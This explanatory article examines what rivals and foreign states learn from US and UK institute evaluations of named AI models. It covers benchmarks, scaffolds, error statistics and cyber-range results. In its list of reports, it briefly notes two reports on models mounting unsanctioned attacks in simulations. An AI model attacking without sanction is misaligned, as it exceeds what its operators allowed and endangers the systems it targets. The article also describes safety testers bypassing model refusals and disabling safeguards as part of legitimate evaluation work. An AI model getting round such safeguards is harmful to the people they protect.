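# What rivals and foreign states learn from government reports on named AI models

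## What are these reports, and who publishes them?

Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test advanced AI models for abilities that could affect public safety and national security, such as hacking or handling dangerous biology. Since late 2024 they have published some results that name the model, so anyone, including competitors and foreign governments, can read how a company's product scored.

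The first joint publication covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), access to the model for a limited period before its release. The institutes separately tested its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and tried to bypass the refusals Anthropic had built into it. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October 2024. On 19 November they published scores in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, alongside those of an older Claude and two models from OpenAI, a direct competitor. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results of parallel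 testing. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* had already disclosed that the tests took place, but not the institutes' scores.

A capability profile is a published set of test results showing what one named model can and cannot do. How much a rival can learn from it depends on who tested the model, on what terms and by what method.

### The two institutes

UK AISI has tested models since November 2023. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note later added to its post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (UK AISI, 2024). It kept the abbreviation.

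The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency, has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established US AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the center itself. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

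Companies give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily. Under President Biden, the leading US developers agreed to share details of their models with the new institute at the Commerce Department. UK AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The index of posts in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access. A company that dislikes what an institute publishes can presumably turn down the next test, so both institutes have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

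That bargain matters much less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. Outside testers can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, and they need the developer's consent to test it before release.

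Other governments have begun to do the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Four kinds of report

The oldest kind of report covers a joint pre-release test of a domestic model. The two institutes published two of these in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both reports cover several domains and describe their methods at length. The model tested may differ from the one customers later get. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that the version they had tested lacked the full set of protections planned for release.

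Most evaluations of foreign models come from the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI began in September 2025 by testing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four US models on 19 benchmarks. Besides ability, it examined the models' price, how easily attackers could hijack them, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and how many people downloaded them. CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and later DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Because these reports are meant to compare countries, each one also contains scores for named American models.

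A third group of reports covers a single subject, usually cyber. The clearest example is UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected users for defensive work. UK AISI tested the model with capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Some reports belong to two groups. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, is both a cyber report and an evaluation of a Chinese model.

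Another type, the trends report, pools findings from many models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. UK AISI wrote that it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of the report's charts show the best score any model had reached by a given date.

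The list below gives the main reports in date order. UK AISI leaves some of its posts undated. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) links to the Mythos Preview evaluation, so that evaluation was published by 14 April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the follow-up to 13 May. For GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) gives a release date nine days after the date on the report.

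- 19 November 2024: US AISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- 18 December 2024: US AISI and UK AISI on OpenAI's o1
- 30 September 2025: CAISI on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1
- 12 December 2025: CAISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking
- 18 December 2025: UK AISI, first trends report
- By 14 April 2026: UK AISI on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview
- Between 28 April and 5 May 2026: UK AISI on the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5
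- 1 May 2026: CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro
- 13 May 2026: UK AISI on a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, as Shah reported
- Between 7 and 21 July 2026: UK AISI on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber
- 17 July 2026: CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.2
- 23 July 2026: UK AISI and CAISI on the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3
- 17 September 2026: CAISI on the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3
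- 28 September 2026: UK AISI on unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations
- 23 October 2026: UK AISI on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack
- 30 October 2026: Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.3, as 日本時事新聞 reported

The US government halted most publication in June 2026, and all later American entries concern Chinese models. Since the GLM-5.3 assessment, the American body has posted guidance on test methods and incident response on its news page, but no new scores for a named model.

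### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Cybench, which US AISI used in 2024, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional competitions. Researchers at Stanford University developed it and made it public, so any laboratory can run it. Developers can also train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill. The institutes therefore hold out some tests, keeping the tasks private. PortBench, a held-out test built by CAISI, measures how well a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Rivals can get a PortBench score only when CAISI publishes one.

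In many tests the model works as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it act. In the loop described in US AISI and UK AISI's (2024) technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the software sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action. The software turns that reply into a command, runs it inside an isolated computer environment, adds the output to the record and starts again, until the model finishes the task or uses up its allowance.

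Testers call this surrounding software a scaffold. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A published score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, which CAISI thinks is likely due to differences in instructions, scaffold and budget. A rival can meaningfully compare its own score with CAISI's only if it knows these settings.

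Scores also depend on how many attempts testers allow at each task and how long each attempt may run, measured in messages or tokens (short pieces of text). For o1, US AISI allowed ten attempts at each Cybench task and 100 messages per attempt. For Mythos Preview, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. UK AISI expected better results with more tokens, so these scores are best read as what the model achieved within the limit.

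When an agent attempts each task several times, its success can be measured in two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@N is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in at least one of N attempts, and it is more relevant when a user can easily check whether an attempt worked and try again. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. At *p* = 0.1, the chance of success is 10% with one try and about 65% with ten. Anyone comparing two models has to check that both figures count attempts the same way.

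The institutes usually report a standard error with each score, which estimates how much the score might have changed if they had picked different tasks of the same kind. In the Claude report, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model solves half of 40 tasks, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.5/√40, or 8 percentage points, so a three-point lead over another model on that test is very weak evidence that the model is better. The standard error does not reflect how much a different scaffold would have changed the score.

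To put a score in context, the institutes run other models, called reference models, on the same tests. The Claude report includes two from OpenAI.

Safeguards are the developer's measures against harmful use. A developer can train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and can add safeguards to the service around it, such as a second model that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. Testers who want to measure a model's full capability need to remove these safeguards, because a refusal looks like a failure at the task. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the service-level safeguards disabled and the trained refusals still active. The public versions have the service-level safeguards switched on, so a customer who repeated the tests could get lower scores.

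### The readers, and what a report adds

Competitive intelligence is the lawful gathering and analysis of information about a rival, as opposed to espionage or the theft of trade secrets. Reading a government report on a competitor's model is one of its simplest forms.

Competing laboratories in the same country sell to the same customers and would want to know where a rival's model is strong or weak. Foreign developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai share that interest and can also read the American assessment of their own products. Foreign governments are more likely to care about the distance between countries than about any single product. These are inferences from what each group stands to gain, and there is little direct evidence of how they use the reports. In one documented case, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026),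 Anthropic's own study of that model, cited CAISI's assessment of it. The study appeared on 29 September 2026, twelve days after the assessment. A competitor's staff therefore read the report and used it in a public argument about risk, but whether it changed Anthropic's plans is unknown.

Rivals and foreign states may already know much of what a report contains. The useful measure is added information, meaning what a reader learns from the report beyond the developer's publications and the reader's own tests. This depends on the reader, since a large laboratory can run tests that a small ministry cannot. It also depends on the date, because a score for an unreleased model may add a lot until the model goes on sale and others can test it themselves.

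The scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment differ widely in how easily a rival could have produced them. Z.ai had published no results on cyber benchmarks, so CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, went beyond what the developer had disclosed. But ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 is free to download, so a competent rival could have produced much the same score, and CAISI mainly saved it the work. The same table has a score for Mythos Preview on PortBench. That test was private, the model was closed to most of the world, and CAISI had run it with the service-level safeguards off, so a rival without special access could not have produced that score itself.

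## What did the first joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 disclose?

Later models have overtaken the two that US AISI and UK AISI tested in late 2024. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of 86 tracked models at its release and has since fallen to 124th of 248, according to the *o1* page in the research group Epoch AI's model database. The scores below are therefore out of date, but they still help show what a report of this kind reveals, because the institutes published far more than headline figures.

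A competitor could read the two reports to find out how capable each model is, how far it is ahead of or behind other models, what its specific weaknesses are, and how the government tests models.

### Level and distance

The o1 report covers the same three areas of ability as the Sonnet report. To test cyber ability, US AISI used the 40 public Cybench challenges. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts grade each one by the skill a person would need to solve it. The grades include "technical non-expert", meaning someone with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", meaning someone with one to three years of professional experience.

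US AISI tested AI development with MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent must make a machine-learning model better or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% equals the best human result. UK AISI added its own software and general reasoning tasks.

The table compares each main score with that of the best reference model in the same report. The cyber rows show Pass@10 scores (at least one success in ten attempts).

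| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best reference model | o1 (December) | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI cyber, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

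Both models could do most of the non-expert hacking tasks and roughly a third of the apprentice ones. It is harder to judge from the reports how far one developer led another. In four of the six November rows, the best reference model was Anthropic's own previous Sonnet, so the gap shows how much Anthropic had improved its product, not how far it led OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o was much further behind in UK AISI's cyber tests, completing 52% of the non-expert tasks and none of the apprentice ones.

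US AISI tested the models on biology with five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory research. (UK AISI withheld its own biology results.) Sonnet did worse than human experts on three sets, about as well on one that involved reading tables, and slightly better on one about DNA and protein sequences. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on every set except the one with tables.

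US AISI and UK AISI reported that they could routinely get past Sonnet's built-in protections, which was consistent with earlier research on other systems. They did not describe the attacks in enough detail for others to use them. They also did not run these tests on any OpenAI model, and the o1 report has no safeguard section. Readers therefore could not tell whether any competitor's protections were stronger than Sonnet's.

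### Specific weaknesses

The detailed tables add most by showing where a model fails, which an average reveals little about. For each Cybench challenge, US AISI listed the share of ten attempts in which each model succeeded, next to the time the first human team had needed in the original competition. No model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. That gave a competitor a rough upper limit for the whole field, including its own model.

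The same table shows that o1's lead on Cybench came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one, so its apparent strength in cryptography rests mostly on a single challenge.

US AISI also plotted how success grew with the number of messages an agent could use. Cutting Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%. o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had levelled off. A rival could infer that o1 made better use of long attempts, and that a test with a tight message limit would understate its ability.

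When US AISI gave the models a programming environment with standard bioinformatics software, Sonnet's score on questions about biological sequences rose significantly, above that of the human experts. The same tools had no clear effect on scores for molecular cloning questions. On those questions, o1 matched the experts only when US AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 tries.

US AISI then changed some of the sequence questions from multiple choice to open-ended, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. This small finding is useful to a competitor because it suggests that the multiple-choice scores overstated the models' ability.

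Some observations concern how Sonnet worked. UK AISI staff read its attempts to write a program that removes duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. Sonnet tried more approaches than the other models did, but it did not test its program on a sample of the data or measure which parts were slow. It often chose a reasonable solution without experimenting first. Anthropic could use these observations to improve its training, and so could any other developer whose model had the same habit.

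The most visible weakness was in the early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, and they warned that a version better optimized for tool use might score higher.

Results on Bugged Tools, a group of UK AISI tasks, suggest how large the problem may have been. The model had to give a correct answer even if the tools it relied on were faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview, and 72% for Sonnet. UK AISI ran a thousand variants of the task, which reduced the standard error to two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The cause may have been o1 itself, the unfinished version or the software around it. A competitor who concluded that o1 was bad with tools might therefore have been wrong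 about the version customers got.

### The government's own methods

The reports also disclosed a good deal about the testers. They listed the limits on attempts and messages, the software available to the agents, and the changes US AISI made to public benchmarks. For example, US AISI dropped four of MLAgentBench's 13 tasks because they had little or no usable starting code. It also printed the full instructions for the model that graded answers in the safeguard tests. That model was a non-public version of Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests, so US AISI evidently had access to one.

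A foreign government would probably have cared more about the gaps in the testing. UK AISI's difficulty scale goes up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but in December 2024 only two of its tasks reached expert level and none went higher. It had no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into granting access) or of knowledge about critical national infrastructure. A hostile reader could work out from these gaps which abilities the published British tests could not yet measure. It is not publicly known whether any did. The o1 report also lists the National Security Agency among the bodies whose experts reviewed the models' attempts at Cybench.

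### How much the scores can bear

Some of the comparisons between models depend on a single task. On 40 challenges, 32.5% and 35% are 13 and 14 solved. On the 14 apprentice-level tasks in the Sonnet report, 36% and 29% are five and four solved. The 79% and 90% in the o1 report are 23 and 26 tasks, if UK AISI again used 29 tasks at that level.

A few figures are inconsistent. The o1 technical report gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in its summary and 36% in its body. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the shorter account published alongside it, also gives 36%. But the technical report counts 13 tasks at this level, and five out of 13 would be 38%. In the Sonnet report, the previous Sonnet's MLAgentBench score is 48% in the summary and 46% in the detailed table. These discrepancies are small, but they are as large as some of the score differences a rival might want to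 interpret.

The institutes reported that o1 scored 45% on Cybench, with a standard error of 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 61%. Sonnet scored 35% in the same report, well inside that range.

This way of comparing them is too pessimistic, though, because both models attempted the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the reasoning. If the tasks in a test happen to be easy, both models score higher and the difference between them barely moves. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is therefore

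SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. If the models took unrelated tests, r would be zero and the last term would vanish. The more they agree on which tasks are hard, the more that term subtracts.

The per-task table lets an outsider do this calculation. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including all 14 that Sonnet solved, so their results differ on only four challenges and r is about 0.8. Without pairing, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 11 points and means very little. Pairing reduces the standard error to just under 5 points, which makes the difference slightly more than twice its standard error. That would usually count as statistically significant.

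Even this is probably too generous. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that error bars based on the theorem were usually too narrow. They advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

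A cruder check doesn't need the theorem. If o1 and Sonnet were equally able, each challenge that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. The chance that o1 would win all four is 1 in 16, and the chance that either model would win all four is 1 in 8. On one of the four, o1 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. So o1 was probably somewhat better at this kind of task, but a careful competitor would not have relied much on that conclusion.

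Averaging over repeated attempts also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining averaging with pairing can significantly reduce the smallest difference a test can detect. Averaged over all ten attempts at each challenge, o1 succeeded 34.5% of the time and Sonnet 29.8%, which halves o1's apparent lead.

In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company that only wants to top a Cybench ranking can rely on benchmark accuracy, but to find out whether a rival's model is better at hacking, it needs generalized accuracy, and Cybench's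 40 challenges are a small sample for estimating that.

The best check on the November figures came a month later, when the institutes tested the released version of the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model for o1. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49%. The December average left out one of the nine tasks used in November, but that doesn't explain the drop, because Sonnet's November score would have been 58% without that task. US AISI had also changed the limit on each attempt from 60 messages to 100 messages or two hours of tool use, and increased the number of attempts from five to ten.

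Scores on individual tasks moved much more. On a task to make a language model run faster, the previous Sonnet scored 47% in November and the upgraded one 10%, which made it look as if the upgrade had damaged a useful skill. In December the previous Sonnet scored 3% and the upgraded one 9%. A rival who had acted on the November result would have been responding to a weakness that probably did not exist.

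US AISI and UK AISI warned that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and served only to help interpret the results. They called the findings preliminary and partial, and said nobody should read them as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release. They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, although the models differed in price and a buyer might prefer many attempts with a cheap model.

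The institutes' most important warning was that they had tuned the agents in the November tests particularly for the two versions of Sonnet. As a result, some differences between models, especially small differences, might be arbitrary. The tuning made sense because the institutes wanted to know whether the new model was significantly more dangerous than existing ones, and a badly fitted agent could have hidden that. But it makes the comparison between the two Sonnets fairer than the comparison with OpenAI's models, which might have scored higher with agents built around them. A competitor would most want to know the gap between rival companies' models, and the Sonnet report was poorly designed to measure it.

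### What Anthropic had already published

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* from October 2024 gave scores on many public benchmarks, such as 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified. It gave conclusions but no figures on the dangerous abilities that interested the institutes. Anthropic reported that the upgraded Sonnet had improved at certain types of capture-the-flag challenge, tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and software engineering. It judged that the model did not need the next level of protection in its safety policy.

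The institutes published figures for cyber, biology and AI development that were not in the addendum. Anthropic had already disclosed an improvement, but the institutes estimated its size. On Cybench it was tiny, with the upgraded model succeeding in 26.5% of attempts and the previous one in 25.3%. A competitor worried by Anthropic's mention of stronger capabilities "across all domains" might have found the small gain reassuring.

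Anthropic had already reported that the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. The institutes tested how well the model's safeguards held up against someone determined to get round them, which that figure does not measure. Their finding was new as an official result, but several of their techniques were already public, so a capable rival could probably have reached the same conclusion.

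The institutes also published a new comparison between Sonnet's scores and those of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic had left the o1 family out of its tables, saying the models were difficult to compare because they do a lot of computation before they respond. OpenAI could have run the public tests on both models itself, but it could not have run UK AISI's 32 private challenges.

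## What can a rival learn that it could not find out by testing the model itself?

Once a model is on sale, a competitor can buy access and run its own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users, to programmers, and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI announced its own scores for the model, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. By 8 September a customer had published results too. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported that the model scored 82.1% for working code and 34.1% for secure code on a set of real-world programming tasks, up from 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

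Private firms also run hacking tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, scored the model at 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, ranks American and Chinese models on multi-step attacks against a network.

A rival's own tests also suit its purposes better than a government institute's, because it can use its customers' tasks, choose the budget and read every attempt. The institute's settings will rarely match the rival's. The reports add more when the rival does not have the test, cannot get the model, or can get the model only with its safeguards on.

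### A model that was not for sale

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy research group IAPS. UK AISI published scores for the model within about a week.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model had completed any task at that level. It was the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence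 about its skill with industrial equipment.

A rival without access to the model could not have produced any of these figures. It could read Anthropic's own claims, but skeptics argued that these were exaggerated, so a score from a body with no product to sell was useful even where it only confirmed them. Some competitors did have access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on its experience with the model, and Amazon develops its own models.

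The April scores had a flaw that readers could not have seen at the time. About two weeks later UK AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. On expert-level tasks GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI seemed to have caught up, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) drew roughly that conclusion. In May, however, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as the institute reported in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

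Epoch AI identified the stronger version as the one Anthropic had given to Glasswing participants on 7 April. If that is right, a competitor who relied on the first report was comparing itself with a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using. The report gave the competitor a score it could not have obtained by itself, but for about a month that score understated what the partners' model could do.

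Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally able, the newer one would still have led by three or more completions on The Last Ones up to about 13% of the time by chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, but a rival could not have estimated its size from these counts.

### Testing with the safeguards off

UK AISI warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it then built harder ones. On 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no weak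 route planted for models to find. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12, and an infrastructure fault cut the other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although UK AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute had disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards for all three models and wrote that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

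Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they can be compared only by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. The medians are probably the most useful numbers in the report to a competitor, because they show how much OpenAI had improved between two models with the same success rate.

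An outside customer could not have measured the success rates, times or costs, because it did not have the range and could not switch off the safeguards, which make a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk, and a competitor's account might well look higher-risk after weeks of attack simulations.

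Better safeguards make a rival's own tests less informative. Suppose a customer runs the same hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Astra, the newer model. Astra is more capable but refuses more often, so the customer could underestimate the improvement or even conclude that Astra is worse. The test correctly measures what ordinary users can do with the product, but it is a poor measure of the underlying model, which a competing laboratory or a foreign intelligence service would want to understand.

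Approved security users are a partial exception. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Daybreak program gives them a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests. These users could presumably test the model under conditions closer to UK AISI's, though OpenAI still monitors how they use it.

Rivals already knew GPT-6.2 Astra's general level of cyber capability from OpenAI. In August, before the model's release, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top tier for cyber capability in its safety framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating when it launched Astra on 17 November, two weeks before UK AISI published its report. The report added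 independent support for the rating, along with a success rate, a time and a price.

UK AISI's result suggests a higher limit to GPT-6 Astra's abilities than a reader would have inferred from the private testing alone. Irregular had found that those abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may still be compatible, because Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in some respects. It had automated controls but no security staff watching and responding, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9 reported that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network.

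UK AISI's count of 12 successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate somewhat below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The institute also described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves a range may be able to do harder things that the range does not test.

### Private tests and expert labor

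A serious competitor could have afforded the computing, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000 at the median price. Building the test would have been the larger obstacle. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. UK AISI has described The Last Ones in a paper, but a rival that wanted a comparable score would still have to build the network, and it could not be sure that its version was equally hard.

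The largest developers can afford this. OpenAI, for example, has 15 cyber ranges of its own and reports its models' results on them in its safety documents, but it has no way to test Anthropic's restricted models on them. Smaller companies and most ministries lack both the ranges and the models.

UK AISI also used expert labor to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated how long a human expert would need for each task in its main set of cyber tests, and it timed real experts on over a third of the tasks. It then used the models' success rates to calculate a time horizon, the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

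In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. A foreign government planning its defenses would care more about that growth rate than about any one model's score. But it could have got a similar estimate elsewhere. The non-profit METR measures time horizons for software tasks, and AISI staff used its results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

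The test set also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once UK AISI removed the token limit. The published horizons for these two models are therefore very uncertain at the upper end, and a reader cannot use them to tell which model is better at long tasks.

### Rivals that cannot buy access openly

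Some rivals cannot use a closed-weight model as ordinary customers because the developer does not serve their country or its terms of service forbid what they want to do. A government report may give them results that other companies could get by running their own tests, and even scores on public benchmarks are more useful to them.

Some people get around such barriers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that in November 2026 the NCSC attributed the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks partly to "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. A foreign laboratory could presumably use the same sellers, but it would get the public version with the safeguards on and would have to trust the seller about which model was answering. An official report at least identifies the model and the test conditions.

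### How much outsiders pieced together about Mythos Preview

A rival can also collect what other people have published. In June 2026 Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. It combined about 15 benchmarks into an index that lets readers compare models tested on different benchmarks. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

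Only two of the 15 entries in Epoch AI's appendix come from a government body, UK AISI. They cover its capture-the-flag tasks, which Epoch AI split by difficulty into four benchmarks, and its cyber ranges. The other 13 rely on developers, academics and private firms. Anthropic published a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview on a test built by Irregular that resembles a cyber range. The security company XBOW had access to the model and released results from its private benchmark.

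The government contributed more than a count of entries suggests. Epoch AI listed four sources of the big jumps that put Mythos Preview so far ahead: the cyber ranges, ExploitBench, another public test and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. UK AISI had also tested the stronger version of the model, while several other comparisons still used the earlier one. Without UK AISI's figures, an outsider could still have concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance, but with less confidence and less evidence about attacks on whole networks.

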